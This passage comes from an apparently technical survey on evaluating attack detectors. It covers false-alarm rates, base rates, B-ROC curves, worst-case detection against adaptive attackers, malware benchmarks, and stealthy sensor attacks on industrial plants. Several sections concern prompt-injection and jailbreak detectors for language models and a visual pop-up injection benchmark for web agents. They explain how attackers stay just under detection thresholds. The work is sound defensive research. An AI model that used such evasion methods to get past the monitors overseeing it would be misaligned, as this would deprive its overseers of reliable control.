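With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could raise the FPR to about 9%, but most of these figures are higher. MTK also had a lower FPR when the researchers calibrated it on equally small samples of ToxicChat, so sample size doesn't explain the gap. Part of the explanation for MTK and the linear probe is that their designers had also used Dolly prompts as examples of benign text. Dolly prompts therefore got unusually low scores, which made the threshold too low for prompts from other sources.

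A threshold that is too low also inflates detection. On Llama-2, MTK detected an average of 96.5% of attacks across 12 families at the Dolly threshold. It detected 57.0% with a threshold set on ToxicChat, which gave a measured FPR of 5.4%. Reporting 96.5% detection at a 5% FPR would be misleading, because that detection rate requires the low Dolly threshold, and the 5% FPR holds only for Dolly prompts. All these attacks were static, so an adaptive attacker could probably evade detection more often at either threshold.

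Thresholds set on ToxicChat carried over better, though not perfectly, to WildChat, another collection of real conversations. This suggests that operators should calibrate on traffic like their own. But live traffic can contain unlabelled attacks, which raise the threshold. If 2% of the calibration sample is attacks that score higher than every benign input, a threshold that only 1% of the sample exceeds will miss half of those attacks.

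### Harmless text about security

An average false-positive rate over ordinary traffic can still hide a higher rate for users whose inputs look like attacks. PIDS-Bench tests for this with two sets of hard benign prompts. One has 872 prompts about security, system prompts and similar topics, taken from public collections. Shire and Kim selected them by subject, not because a detector had flagged them. The other has 600 prompts written to resemble injections without trying to manipulate the model, such as security lessons and analyses of attacks.

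They trained three detectors: DeBERTa and DistilBERT, which are neural language models, and a simpler classifier based on word frequencies. These are the FPRs at a fixed threshold of 0.5, with the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for the ordinary test set:

| Test | DeBERTa | DistilBERT | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, ordinary test set | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| FPR, ordinary prompts | 1.2% | 2.5% | 5.1% |
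| FPR, security-related prompts from public collections | 31.4% | 46.1% | 46.2% |
| FPR, prompts written as hard cases | 48.1% | 48.4% | 33.2% |

DeBERTa almost always ranked attacks above ordinary prompts, yet it flagged nearly a third of harmless security-related prompts from public sources. Labelling errors can't account for this. Two people independently checked 200 of the hard cases. The first judged 197 to be benign, and the second agreed on all but one of the 200.

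Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or above with an FPR of 10% or less on the public security-related prompts. For DeBERTa, the lowest FPR that met the F1 requirement averaged 22.6%. In one of its training runs, 32% of the hard cases scored 0.9 or more, well inside the range for attacks.

Adding hard benign examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on the 600 written cases, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained. An evaluator who tested only on the written cases would have concluded that the extra training had worked. Hard test cases should therefore come from a different source than hard training cases.

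These percentages don't predict the FPR in a particular deployment, because that depends on how much of the traffic is about security. If 5% of benign prompts resemble the public security-related set and the rest resemble the ordinary test set, DeBERTa's overall FPR is about 2.7%, and more than half of its false alarms come from that 5%. On a help desk for security engineers, where the share might be 50%, the FPR would be about 16%. Other subjects can matter as much. At the same threshold, the word-frequency detector flagged none of the medical texts in another test and 25% of the legal ones.

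### Retraining on the test attacks

A detector can also raise its detection rate by flagging everything that resembles a known attack. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measures how many false alarms this can cause. The benchmark tests AI agents that browse websites for a user. The attacker shows the agent a pop-up with an ordinary message, such as a request to sign in again, and a button that leads to a malicious page or download. The attack counts as a compromise if the agent completes the harmful action, such as typing into a fake login form, before the detector raises an alarm.

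One of the detectors, WARD-2B, barely helped against these pages. Zhang and colleagues then retrained it on the attack pages. To measure false alarms, they replaced the instructions in the pop-ups with legitimate notices and removed the malicious links. They tested agents that see only screenshots and agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and other controls:

| Measure | Agent | Original WARD-2B | Retrained |
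|---|---|---|---|
| Compromises | Screenshots only | 91.5% | 0% |
| Compromises | Screenshots and controls | 87.0% | 0% |
| False alarms, legitimate versions of the pop-ups | Screenshots only | 1.1% | 38.9% |
| False alarms, legitimate versions of the pop-ups | Screenshots and controls | 1.1% | 76.7% |
| False alarms, benign pop-ups from another benchmark | Screenshots only | 0% | 45.6% |
| False alarms, benign pop-ups from another benchmark | Screenshots and controls | 0% | 42.1% |

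The retrained detector has a lower compromise rate than the original but raises more false alarms, so either measure alone would give a misleading comparison. Neither detector is much use on a web full of pop-ups. The original rarely interrupts the agent because it rarely flags anything, including attacks. The retrained version seems to have learned to recognise this style of pop-up more than malicious content.

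The retrained detector still did better than an alarm that stops runs at random. With no detector, the agent that also sees the controls was compromised in 89.3% of runs. Stopping a random 76.7% of runs would have reduced this to about 21%, while the retrained detector reduced it to zero. But the "before" figures of 91.5% and 87.0% match the results for the benchmark's fixed pages, so the zero was probably measured on those pages too. It isn't a worst-case figure, because an attacker who adapted the pop-ups to the retrained detector might do better.

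The choice of benign pages also mattered. In a separate test on clean pages and ordinary cookie banners, none of the detectors that inspect page content, including the original WARD-2B, raised false alarms. A benign set without pop-ups that resemble the attacks would be too easy to expose a detector that had learned to flag pop-ups.

Even when the FPR is held fixed, such retraining can reduce detection of other attacks. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of benign and malicious examples. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious examples with ones resembling a jailbreak family called SAA, which surrounds a harmful request with a template and a suffix. They then recalibrated the threshold to an FPR of 5%. On Vicuna, detection of SAA rose from 1% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 families fell from 56% to 49%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 44% to 32%, and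 average detection of the others fell from 47% to 10%.

### When almost every input is benign

Suppose a detector has an FPR of 0.1% and a worst-case detection probability of 60%, and one input in 100,000 is an attack. Among ten million inputs there are 100 attacks, and the detector catches 60 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 benign inputs. About 0.6% of its alarms (60 of roughly 10,060) are attacks.

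The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem. Write p for the base rate, the fraction of inputs that are attacks, and D for the detection probability:

**share of alarms that are real = pD / (pD + (1 − p) × FPR)**

In this example, catching every attack would raise the share only to 1%. Cutting the FPR to 0.001% while keeping detection at 60% would raise it to 37.5%.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied this argument to a small computer network with two intrusions a day. He assumed a million audit records a day and ten affected records per intrusion, so the base rate was 2 in 100,000. With perfect detection, two thirds of alarms would be real at an FPR of 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% would be at an FPR of 0.1%. Axelsson believed that if most alarms were false, a security officer would soon learn to ignore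 them all, even if there were few enough to investigate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argued that researchers still had no clear idea of what counts as a low false-alarm rate.

A detector can be useful even when few of its alarms are real. In the first example, the detector flags about 10,000 of ten million inputs, and about one in 170 flagged inputs is an attack, compared with one in 100,000 overall. That may be good enough if an alarm only triggers a quick second check, but it would be unacceptable if every alarm blocked a user's account.

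Averages over all inputs are also uninformative when attacks are rare. At a base rate of one in 100,000, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99.999% of the time. F1 depends on the base rate too. DeBERTa's F1 in PIDS-Bench was 0.988, but 53% of those test inputs were attacks. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, with the same detection rate and FPR, only about 7% of alarms would be real and F1 would be about 0.14.

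Biswas found a similar problem with calibration error, a measure of how far a detector's stated probabilities are from the true frequencies. On one kind of injection, the detector Prompt-Guard-2 had an error of only 0.06 over all inputs but 0.91 on the attacks alone. The inputs included 778 benign documents and 60 attacks, so the attacks had little effect on the overall error.

### B-ROC curves

An ordinary ROC curve doesn't show the effect of the base rate. Cárdenas and Baras point out that it is hard to judge by intuition whether an FPR of 0.1% is much better than one of 0.5%. The two points almost coincide on a curve whose horizontal axis runs from 0 to 100%. But with 60% detection and one attack per 1,000 inputs, about 38% of alarms are real attacks at the lower FPR and about 11% at the higher one.

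Cardenas and Baras (2006), in *B-ROC Curves for the Assessment of Classifiers over Imbalanced Data Sets*, introduced the Bayesian ROC (B-ROC) curve, which shows this difference by plotting detection probability against the share of alarms that are false, rather than against the FPR. Each base rate has its own curve, since operators rarely know exactly how common attacks are.

The earlier Gaussian detector, with attacks three standard deviations above benign use, gives these points:

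| FPR | Detection | False alarms, 1 attack in 100 | False alarms, 1 in 1,000 | False alarms, 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 57% | 93% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 46% | 18% | 68% | 99.5% |
| 0.01% | 24% | 4% | 30% | 98% |

Each of the last three columns, plotted against detection, gives part of one B-ROC curve. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, an operator might accept 24% detection so that most alarms are real. If one in 100,000 is an attack, 98% of alarms are still false at that detection rate, so the operator would need a better detector or a second check.

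Cárdenas and colleagues show that, at a given base rate, the share of alarms that are false depends only on the ratio of the FPR to the detection probability. If a detector catches 90% of static attacks but only 9% of the least detectable attacks, the operator must cut the FPR to a tenth to keep that share the same against an adaptive attacker. Lowering the FPR means raising the threshold, which reduces detection further.

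For a known base rate, the worst-case detection probability gives the lowest possible share of alarms caused by real attacks, because every other permitted attack triggers the alarm at least as often. But attackers can lower the base rate by attacking less often, so evaluators should show this share for a range of base rates, as a B-ROC plot does.

### Alarms per message, session and user

Operators also need to know how many false alarms to expect, which depends on what the detector counts as one input. In Axelsson's network, which generates a million audit records a day, an FPR of 0.1% means about 1,000 false alarms a day if each record is an input, but about 100 if each input is an event of ten records.

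Suppose 100,000 people use a chatbot every day, each sending ten messages in one session, and a detector has an FPR of 0.1% per message. If false alarms are independent, the same detector has three quite different FPRs:

| Unit | Chance of at least one false alarm | Number affected |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 0.1% | About 1,000 messages a day |
| Session of ten messages | 1.0% | About 1,000 sessions a day |
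| User over 30 days | 26% | About 26,000 users a month |

Even at an FPR of 0.1%, an operator that suspends users after one alarm would suspend a quarter of them within a month.

False alarms are rarely independent, however. The PIDS-Bench results suggest that many would fall on people who write about security. At the extreme, the 1,000 daily false alarms could all come from the same 100 people, with every message they send triggering one. Only 0.1% of users would then be affected, but they couldn't use the chatbot at all. Evaluators with data on individual users can report how false alarms are distributed across users, as well as the total.

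Evaluators have to measure detection and false positives over the same unit. If they count an attack as detected when any message in a session raises an alarm, they should also count a benign session as a false positive when any of its messages does. Otherwise, in a ten-message session, the detector has ten chances to catch the attack, while the FPR covers only one chance of a false alarm. For a monitor that runs continuously, such as the ones Blakely tested at a budget of about three false alarms a day, the average time between false alarms can be a clearer measure.

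### What the area under the curve hides

The AUC weights every FPR from 0 to 100% equally, so the region below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to it. A detector that catches no attacks at FPRs below 1% and all of them at higher FPRs has an AUC of 0.99, but an operator who can tolerate an FPR of only 0.1% would catch no attacks with it.

Two detectors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of attacks at a low false-positive rate (FPR). Suppose detector A scores 80% of attacks higher than any benign input and scores the rest like random benign inputs. Detector B scores every attack below the top 10% of benign inputs and above all the others. Both have an AUC of 0.90. At an FPR of 1%, A catches about 80% of attacks and B catches none.

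Tehabsim and colleagues found cases similar to detector B. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for the SAA family but caught only 0.2% of those attacks at a measured FPR of 3.2%. If the attack and benign scores had been normally distributed with equal spread, the same AUC would have meant about 55% detection at that FPR.

Choosing a detector by its AUC can also lead to the wrong choice. On Llama-3, MTK had a higher average AUC over the 12 families than the linear probe (0.962 against 0.938), but with thresholds set for an FPR of 1%, MTK caught an average of 17% of attacks and the probe caught 42%. Both detectors missed SAA entirely at that FPR, so the worst-case detection rate was 0% for each, despite these averages.

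### Why operating points form steps

A measured ROC curve has coarse steps when the sample is small. With 200 calibration inputs, each one that crosses the threshold changes the measured FPR by 0.5 percentage points. An FPR of 1% depends on two inputs, and an FPR of 0.1% is too fine to measure. Reliable estimates need far more inputs because such small counts vary a lot by chance.

Tied scores make the FPR change in larger steps as the threshold moves. If 3% of benign inputs share the highest possible score, every threshold gives an FPR of either zero or at least 3%, unless the operator flags some of the tied inputs at random. Some detectors, such as intrusion detectors that match activity against known attack signatures, give only a verdict and no score. Cárdenas and colleagues note that such a detector generally has a single operating point, apart from the trivial choices of flagging everything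 or nothing. If the FPR at that point is too high, the operator can't lower it by moving a threshold.

The detection rate can change in much larger steps than the FPR, because attacks made with the same method often get nearly the same score. For SAA on Llama-2, MTK's detection rose from 11% to 100% as the measured FPR went from 5.4% to 7.6%. A slightly different calibration sample could therefore have made the detector look either nearly useless or perfect against this attack. Reporting only "detection at an FPR of 5%" would hide this, so evaluators should report the FPR they measured and the detection rates at nearby thresholds.

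### Attackers who want false alarms

So far, nobody has tampered with the benign inputs, but some attackers want to cause false alarms. Cárdenas and colleagues describe an intruder who sends packets crafted to trigger an intrusion detector but that prove harmless when the operator investigates. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that use adversarial prompts or poisoned training data to make a language model's safeguard block a legitimate user's requests.

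Against such an attacker, evaluators need a worst-case FPR, which is the highest alarm rate that permitted changes to benign inputs can cause. Cárdenas and colleagues use a simple model in which the attacker can turn a fraction a of benign events into false alarms:

**FPR under attack = a + (1 − a) × original FPR**

If a is 1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% rises to about 1.1%. In the example with 60% detection and one attack per 100,000 inputs, the share of alarms that are real falls from 0.6% to 0.05%.

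Statistical guarantees on false alarms can fail in the same way. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Conformal Novelty Detection*, Zhang, Pournaderi and colleagues (2025) studied AdaDetect, a method for finding unusual items in a large batch of data. It ranks each item's score against those of benign calibration items, then chooses a cut-off for the whole batch. The method guarantees that the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged items that are false alarms, stays at or below a chosen level. This rate corresponds to the horizontal axis of a B-ROC plot, not to the FPR. The guarantee assumes that benign test items behave like the calibration items, which is no longer true once an attacker alters some of the benign test items.

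In the main experiments, each batch had 900 benign items and 100 unusual ones, with a guaranteed false discovery rate of 10%. Zhang and colleagues altered 200 items to make them look unusual. They tried two attack algorithms, each with full knowledge of the data and with access only to the detector's decisions:

| Data | False discovery rate before | After | Detection before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
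| Credit-card transactions | 8% | 56–64% | 78% | 86–98% |
| Space shuttle sensors | 1% | 65–70% | 84% | 96–99% |
| Network connections | 4% | 45–67% | 88% | 93–96% |
| Mammograms | 4% | 45–61% | 48% | 67–80% |

The number of altered items explains most of the increase. If the detector flags all 200 altered benign items and all 100 unusual ones, two thirds of its alarms are false. The FPR is then at least 22%, because 200 of the 900 benign items raised an alarm. Detection improved under attack, so an evaluation that reported only detection would have made the attack appear to improve the detector. Altering only ten items had little effect, with a false discovery rate of 7% to 10%.

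These results assume a threat model that is generous to the attacker, because the attack algorithms are designed to keep each change small but have no fixed limit on its size. If an attacker has to change a normal transaction heavily to trigger the detector, the altered transaction is arguably unusual and the alarm correct. A worst-case FPR therefore needs a budget and a rule for what still counts as benign, just as worst-case detection needs a budget and a harm floor.

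False alarms can also help an attacker go unnoticed later. Cárdenas and colleagues describe operators who receive more alarms than they can handle and move to an operating point with fewer, until eventually it makes more sense to switch the detector off. In the Gaussian example, an operator who raises the threshold to lower the FPR from 1% to 0.1% also cuts detection of attacks from 75% to 46%.

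## The trade-off curve when the attacker adapts to the threshold

An operator who gets too many false alarms will raise the threshold, and an attacker who knows the new threshold may switch to a different attack. An ordinary ROC curve leaves out this response because testers score one fixed collection of attacks and then vary the threshold. A worst-case curve needs the least detectable attack at each threshold, which may change as the threshold does.

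### A fresh attack for every threshold

Suppose benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker has two options. Attack A always raises the score by 2. Attack B raises the score by 6 in half of all attempts and leaves it unchanged in the other half.

| False-positive rate | Attack A caught | Attack B caught | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 55% | 55% |
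| 1% | 37% | 50% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 50% | 14% |

The two middle columns are points on ordinary ROC curves. The worst-case curve follows whichever is lower, so it switches from B to A as the FPR falls below about 2.4%. An evaluator who looked for the least detectable attack only at an FPR of 10% would choose B and then report 50% detection at an FPR of 0.1%, where the true worst case is 14%. Choosing the attack with the smallest area under the curve would lead to the same error, since the area is 0.75 for B and 0.92 for A.

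Which of two detectors is better can depend on the FPR for the same reason. If the middle columns described two detectors, each facing its own least detectable attack, the first would be better at an FPR of 10% and worse at 1%.

Sometimes one search is enough for the whole curve. If the detector always gives the same input the same score, the attacker can lower that score as far as the constraints allow, and the resulting version evades every threshold that any permitted version could. Worst-case detection at a threshold is then the share of inputs whose lowest reachable score is still above it. Evaluators need a new search at each threshold if scores vary by chance, as in the example, if the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible without crossing the threshold, or if the search stops as soon as the score falls below the threshold.

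An input that stays under a low threshold also stays under a higher one, which has a lower FPR, so evaluators should reuse attacks that succeed at a high FPR when they measure detection at lower ones. If measured worst-case detection rises as the FPR falls, the search at the lower FPR missed a stronger attack.

### Security evaluation curves

Detection also depends on the attacker's budget. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) sets out a general procedure for measuring performance as the budget grows. In its main example, a spammer knows a filter's word weights and can add or disguise up to n words in each message. The filter adds up the weights of the words it finds, so the best attack goes through the words in order of absolute weight, largest first, and makes every change that lowers the score until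 it has made n changes. This gives the lowest score possible with n changes, so one search per budget covers every threshold.

Eight spam filters, trained on 10,000 emails and tested on the next 10,000, performed about equally well without an attack. After 30 to 50 word changes, depending on the filter, all the spam got through at every FPR up to 10%. At the budgets in between, a filter that used logistic regression and 20,000 words clearly did best, which a test without an attack would not have shown.

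*Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of attacks on machine learning, calls such plots security evaluation curves. One of its examples is a robot's object-recognition system that rejects images that differ too much from its training data. The rejection rule helped against small changes to an image but not larger ones, and caused some extra errors when there was no attack.

The budget can also limit tampering with training data. Biggio and colleagues simulated an attacker inserting packets into the web traffic from which an intrusion detector learns what is normal. Without tampering, one setting of the detector performed slightly better than another. The better setting fell behind once about 1% of the training packets came from the attacker, while the other's performance hardly changed until the share passed 30%.

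Biggio and colleagues' third example has no attack budget to vary, so they redrew the ROC curve for each attack. The system admits people by face and fingerprint, and at its threshold it accepts 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors. If an alarm means refusing entry, the false-positive rate is 10% and detection is 99.9%. An impostor with a perfect copy of a user's face cuts detection to 90%, and one with a perfect copy of the fingerprint cuts it to about 30%. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic.

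### A malware benchmark

A recent competition for detectors of malicious Android apps used the same kind of curve with a limit on false positives. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes its rules and results. In the main track, the detector receives each app as a list of about 1.46 million yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests. A detector qualified only if it flagged at most 1% of 5,000 benign apps. The organisers then measured how many of 1,250 malicious apps it caught when an attacker could change up to 25, 50 or 100 features. The detection rate at 100 changes decided the winner.

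| Detector | FPR | No changes | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| SecSVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| SVM-CB | 0.82% | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| DREBIN | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| SAdvNet (did not qualify) | 1.70% | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% |

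*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) introduced SecSVM, which adds up feature weights as DREBIN does but spreads the weight more evenly. On unmodified malware, DREBIN caught slightly more than SecSVM. After 25 changes, DREBIN caught almost none, while SecSVM still caught 15%. Suppose a malicious app scores 10 points above the threshold. If its most suspicious features are worth 4 points each, the attacker can get under the threshold by changing three of them. If no feature is worth more than one point, the attacker must change at least ten.

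C-PCT and SVM-CB swap places twice, but the middle swap, at 25 changes, rests on 57 apps against 52 and could easily be chance.

The competition capped the FPR instead of equalising it. DeepTrust raised 49 false alarms, one below the limit, and DREBIN raised 18. DREBIN's designers could have lowered its threshold and caught more malware within the rules. That probably wouldn't close the gap between DeepTrust's 43% and DREBIN's 0.5%, but a similar change could alter the ranking of detectors with closer scores. Results for SAdvNet, a neural network that DeepTrust uses as one of its parts, show that a higher FPR doesn't always give more worst-case detection. SAdvNet beat DeepTrust at 25 changes and lost at 50 and 100.

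DeepTrust's lead needs a stronger test. It passes each app through up to three stages and reports the confidence of whichever stage makes the decision. Its designers argue that an attacker can't tell which stage that was, which disrupts the search. The attacker in this track had unlimited queries and saw the confidence scores but didn't know the detector's architecture. An attacker who knew about the stages could target each one directly, so part of the lead may come from this attacker's not knowing about them.

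In another track, the attacker altered the app files without knowing the detector or its features, again with a limit of 100 changed features. DeepTrust caught 77.7%, almost as many as without an attack. C-PCT caught 35.8% and SecSVM 11.7%, the reverse of their order in the main track. A curve over budgets therefore describes only one kind of attacker, and the ranking of detectors can change with the attacker's knowledge and access, even at the same nominal budget.

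### An attacker who never raises an alarm

In a factory or a water plant, an attacker who can falsify a sensor reading controls exactly what the detector sees. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, studied detectors that predict each reading from a model of the process. The gap between the prediction and the reported reading is the residual, r. A stateless test raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds the threshold τ. A stateful test keeps a running record. Their main example is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

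**S_next = max(0, S + |r| − δ), with an alarm when S_next exceeds τ**

The allowance δ is larger than the average residual in normal operation, so the sum normally stays close to zero. After an alarm, it restarts from zero.

Urbina and colleagues first tried simple attacks on a room-sized water treatment plant. In one, they reported a falsely high pH so that the plant kept adding acid, and both tests caught it. In another, they kept the acid pump running while reporting that it was off, and only CUSUM caught it. CUSUM also caught several random attacks easily. An ROC curve based on these attacks would have shown 100% detection.

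In this setting, the attacker knows the model, the test and the threshold τ, and always keeps the detection statistic at or below τ. If the operator lowers τ, the attacker makes a smaller change. The detection probability is therefore zero at every threshold by construction, so an ROC curve doesn't distinguish good detectors from bad ones.

Urbina and colleagues therefore replaced both axes. The vertical axis is the greatest deviation that an undetected attack can cause per unit of time, such as the fall in pH per minute. The horizontal axis is the expected time between false alarms, which they estimate by running the plant normally and dividing the length of the run by the number of alarms. For a given time between false alarms, the better detector allows less deviation. In *Evaluating the Security of Anomaly Detection in CPS*, Cárdenas and Daescu give a shorter version, with the FPR on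 one axis and the loss from the worst undetected attack on the other. In one of their examples, the loss is the electricity that a thief can take without being noticed.

Urbina and colleagues prefer the time between false alarms to a false-positive rate because the rate depends on how many decisions the detector makes, and a test like CUSUM can take more readings for some decisions than for others. "One false alarm an hour" also means more to an operator than a probability. They add that this measure deals with the base-rate problem, but it does so only partly, because the share of alarms that are real still depends on how common attacks are.

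### The best attacks on the two tests

Against a stateless test, the attacker reports the predicted value plus or minus τ at every step. Against CUSUM, the attacker makes one jump of τ + δ − S, which brings the sum exactly to the threshold. From then on, each residual can be no larger than δ.

If the detector bases each prediction on the previous reported reading, these errors add up. Suppose a stateless test has a threshold of 10 mm, and a CUSUM test has a threshold of 50 mm and an allowance of 2 mm. In 100 steps, the attacker can move the reading 1,000 mm away from the truth under the stateless test but only 250 mm (50 + 100 × 2) under CUSUM. In five steps, the attacker can move it 50 mm under the stateless test and 60 mm under CUSUM, so the stateless test is slightly better against a very short attack. A report should therefore give the length of the attack with any damage figure.

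These attacks are greedy. At each step the attacker takes the largest deviation available, which may not lead to the largest total deviation. The damage an evaluator finds this way is therefore a lower bound on the worst undetected damage, just as the detection rate of the best attack found is an upper bound on the worst-case detection rate.

### Acidity and water level

The plant normally keeps the water's pH near 7, and a pH below 5 would damage its filter membranes and pipes. Urbina and colleagues compared a linear model with two nonlinear ones, of order 50 and order 100, using CUSUM with each. They ran ten undetected attacks of about four minutes each. At every plotted time between false alarms, the order-100 model allowed the least damage. With it, the attacker needed more than five minutes to push the pH below 5, compared with less than three minutes for the other two. The paper also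 reports a four-minute attack in which the pH stayed above 5 with the order-50 model, which doesn't quite fit unless the thresholds differed. Given enough time, the attacker could push the pH below 5 under any of the models.

This comparison covers times between false alarms of about half a minute to two minutes, a range that few operators would use.

The tank experiment is closer to practice. The plant closes the inlet when the reported water level reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m. The attack begins when the water is at 0.5 m, and the attacker reports a slower rise than the real one. The tank overflows only if the reported level rises at no more than half the real speed, because the water must gain 0.6 m by the time the sensor shows a gain of 0.3 m.

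Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks, averaging 40 minutes each. Under the stateless test, the attacker could overflow the tank unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were very frequent. Under CUSUM, a threshold that produced a false alarm about every 170 minutes still prevented any overflow. At one reading per second, that is one false alarm in about 10,000 readings. The estimate comes from eight hours of normal operation, which would contain only about three false alarms, so the true interval could be quite different.

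CUSUM also did better on recorded data from a large American water utility and in a simulated power grid. In the power grid, the stateless test did better only at an extreme setting where false alarms came every 2.4 seconds on average. On the utility's data, predicting one signal from another that normally moves with it reduced the damage further, as long as the attacker controlled only one of the two.

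The power-grid simulation also shows how much the measure of harm matters. When the attacker tampered with the control commands, one common type of controller gradually corrected the grid's frequency, so the deviation was zero by the end of the attack. But the largest deviation during the attack could still be high, and a sudden change of more than 0.5 Hz can wreck a generator. Measuring only the final deviation would have missed this risk.

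### Later work on stealthy attacks

Urbina and colleagues argue that an attacker who stays undetected can do only limited damage, because they have to imitate plausible physical behaviour. That limit depends on what the detector has learned. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) tested four detectors published at leading security conferences and found three susceptible to false sensor signals that break the physical rules of the process.

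An attack that raises no alarms can also be suspicious if the detector normally raises some. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) therefore defines a stealthy attack as one that keeps the alarm rate at its usual level. If the detector normally flags 1% of readings, the attacker can cross the threshold in 1% of them.

Gualandi and Papadopoulos (2023), in *Worst-Case Impact Assessment of Multi-Alarm Stealth Attacks Against Control Systems*, measured how much this extra freedom helps an attacker on a simulated mass attached to a spring and a damper. They set CUSUM to give a false alarm about every 30 readings, or every 1.5 seconds. That is too many alarms to investigate, so a second monitor counts them and reacts if there are too many or too few. The normal count over an attack of 330 readings is 10 to 12. An attack with no alarms moved the mass by 14.4 units, but the second monitor would react to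 the missing alarms. An attack with ten alarms would stay within the normal count, and it moved the mass by 15.45 units, about 7% further. They had fixed in advance where in the attack the extra alarms could fall, so a different pattern might move the mass further.

They chose such frequent alarms because they wanted the detector to prevent about 90% of the damage. They measure this by the detector's "transparency", which is the damage an attacker can do with the detector in place, as a percentage of the damage without it. With a false alarm every 7.5 seconds, transparency was about 20%. To bring it down to 10%, they needed a false alarm at least every three seconds. But they shortened the attacks along with the time between false alarms, so some of the improvement may come from the shorter attacks.

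Lowering the threshold doesn't always cause many more false alarms. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) derives a limit on the error an attacker can cause, and this limit falls linearly with the threshold. In simulations of 1,000 random systems for 100 seconds each, operators could in many cases start from a threshold high enough to rule out false alarms and lower it by a quarter without a significant increase in false alarms. A threshold that rules out false alarms may therefore let an attacker cause larger errors than necessary.

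### Least detection and greatest harm

Worst-case detection and undetected damage are two ways of reading the same boundary. For a fixed detector and threshold, write D(h) for the lowest detection probability among attacks that do at least h units of harm, and H(β) for the greatest harm among attacks with a detection probability of at most β:

**D(h) = min of P(alarm | π) over policies π with harm(π) ≥ h**

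**H(β) = max of harm(π) over policies π with P(alarm | π) ≤ β**

If D(h) is above β, every attack that does h units of harm has a detection probability above the limit β, so H(β) is below h (assuming some attack attains the maximum). The converse also holds. Urbina and colleagues report H(0), and *Grounds for Suspicion* in effect allows the attacker H(α), where α is the false-positive rate. H(α) is at least as large as H(0) because a higher limit never reduces the harm an attacker can do.

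For example, suppose each unit of harm shifts a normally distributed score up by one standard deviation:

| Figure | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest detection of an attack that does at least 2 units of harm | 37% | 14% |
| Greatest harm with detection of at most 10% | 1.04 units | 1.81 units |

Worst-case detection is the more useful figure when harm is close to all-or-nothing. Malware either runs on a computer or doesn't, so it is of little use to measure how much of it an attacker can run there undetected. Worst-case detection also suits cases where the defender can specify the least harm that matters. For example, *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2025) proves that its detector is unlikely to miss attackers whose interference exceeds a minimum energy.

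Greatest harm is a more useful measure than worst-case detection when the amount of damage can vary and the attacker can choose how much to cause. In the tank experiment, worst-case detection is zero for both tests, although one of them prevents a flood. Engineers can also compare a harm figure with a physical limit, such as the 0.3 m between the closing level and the rim, and set the threshold accordingly. Cárdenas and Daescu found that, in a simulated chemical reactor, a threshold below 1.8 kept undetected attacks from raising the pressure above the safe limit of 3,000 kPa.

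Neither figure covers everything. H(0) leaves out an attacker who doesn't mind being caught, even though such an attacker may do more damage in the minutes before anyone responds than a stealthy one does in an hour. The harm figure can also be unlimited. Urbina and colleagues note that an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can report whatever the detector expects while driving the plant into any state.

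Detectors that allow similar harm can differ in which attacks they catch. In *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes*, Porter, Joshi and colleagues (2018) compared three classical detectors with "dynamic watermarking", in which the controller adds a secret random signal to its commands and checks how the sensor readings relate to it. The damage possible without an alarm was comparable for all four. But in tests that included a real two-wheeled robot, only watermarking consistently caught certain attacks that imitate normal readings. Porter and colleagues therefore measure the damage possible without an alarm, the false-alarm rate and the detection of specific attacks.

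### What a complete report contains

A worst-case figure and a false-alarm figure belong together only if they come from the same detector at the same threshold, and readers need several other facts to interpret them. This table lists those facts for the malware competition's main track and for the tank experiment with CUSUM:

| Item | Malware competition | Water tank |
|---|---|---|
| Benign data | 5,000 apps from 2020–2022 | Eight hours of normal operation |
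| Threshold rule | Designers choose, with an FPR of at most 1% | A range of thresholds, with δ fixed at 0.002 |
| Admissible set | Up to 25, 50 or 100 changed features | False level readings that never cross the threshold |
| Search effort | Unlimited queries allowed | 20 greedy attacks, averaging 40 minutes |
| Type of worst case | Each app altered separately | Largest deviation over the attacks |
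| Uncertainty | Sampling error from 1,250 malicious apps | About three false alarms at the setting that prevents spills |
| Curves | Four budgets, one limit on the FPR | Damage against time between false alarms |

If the attacker was allowed unlimited queries, a report also needs to include how many queries the search actually made and how many times it restarted, because the allowance doesn't show how thorough the search was.

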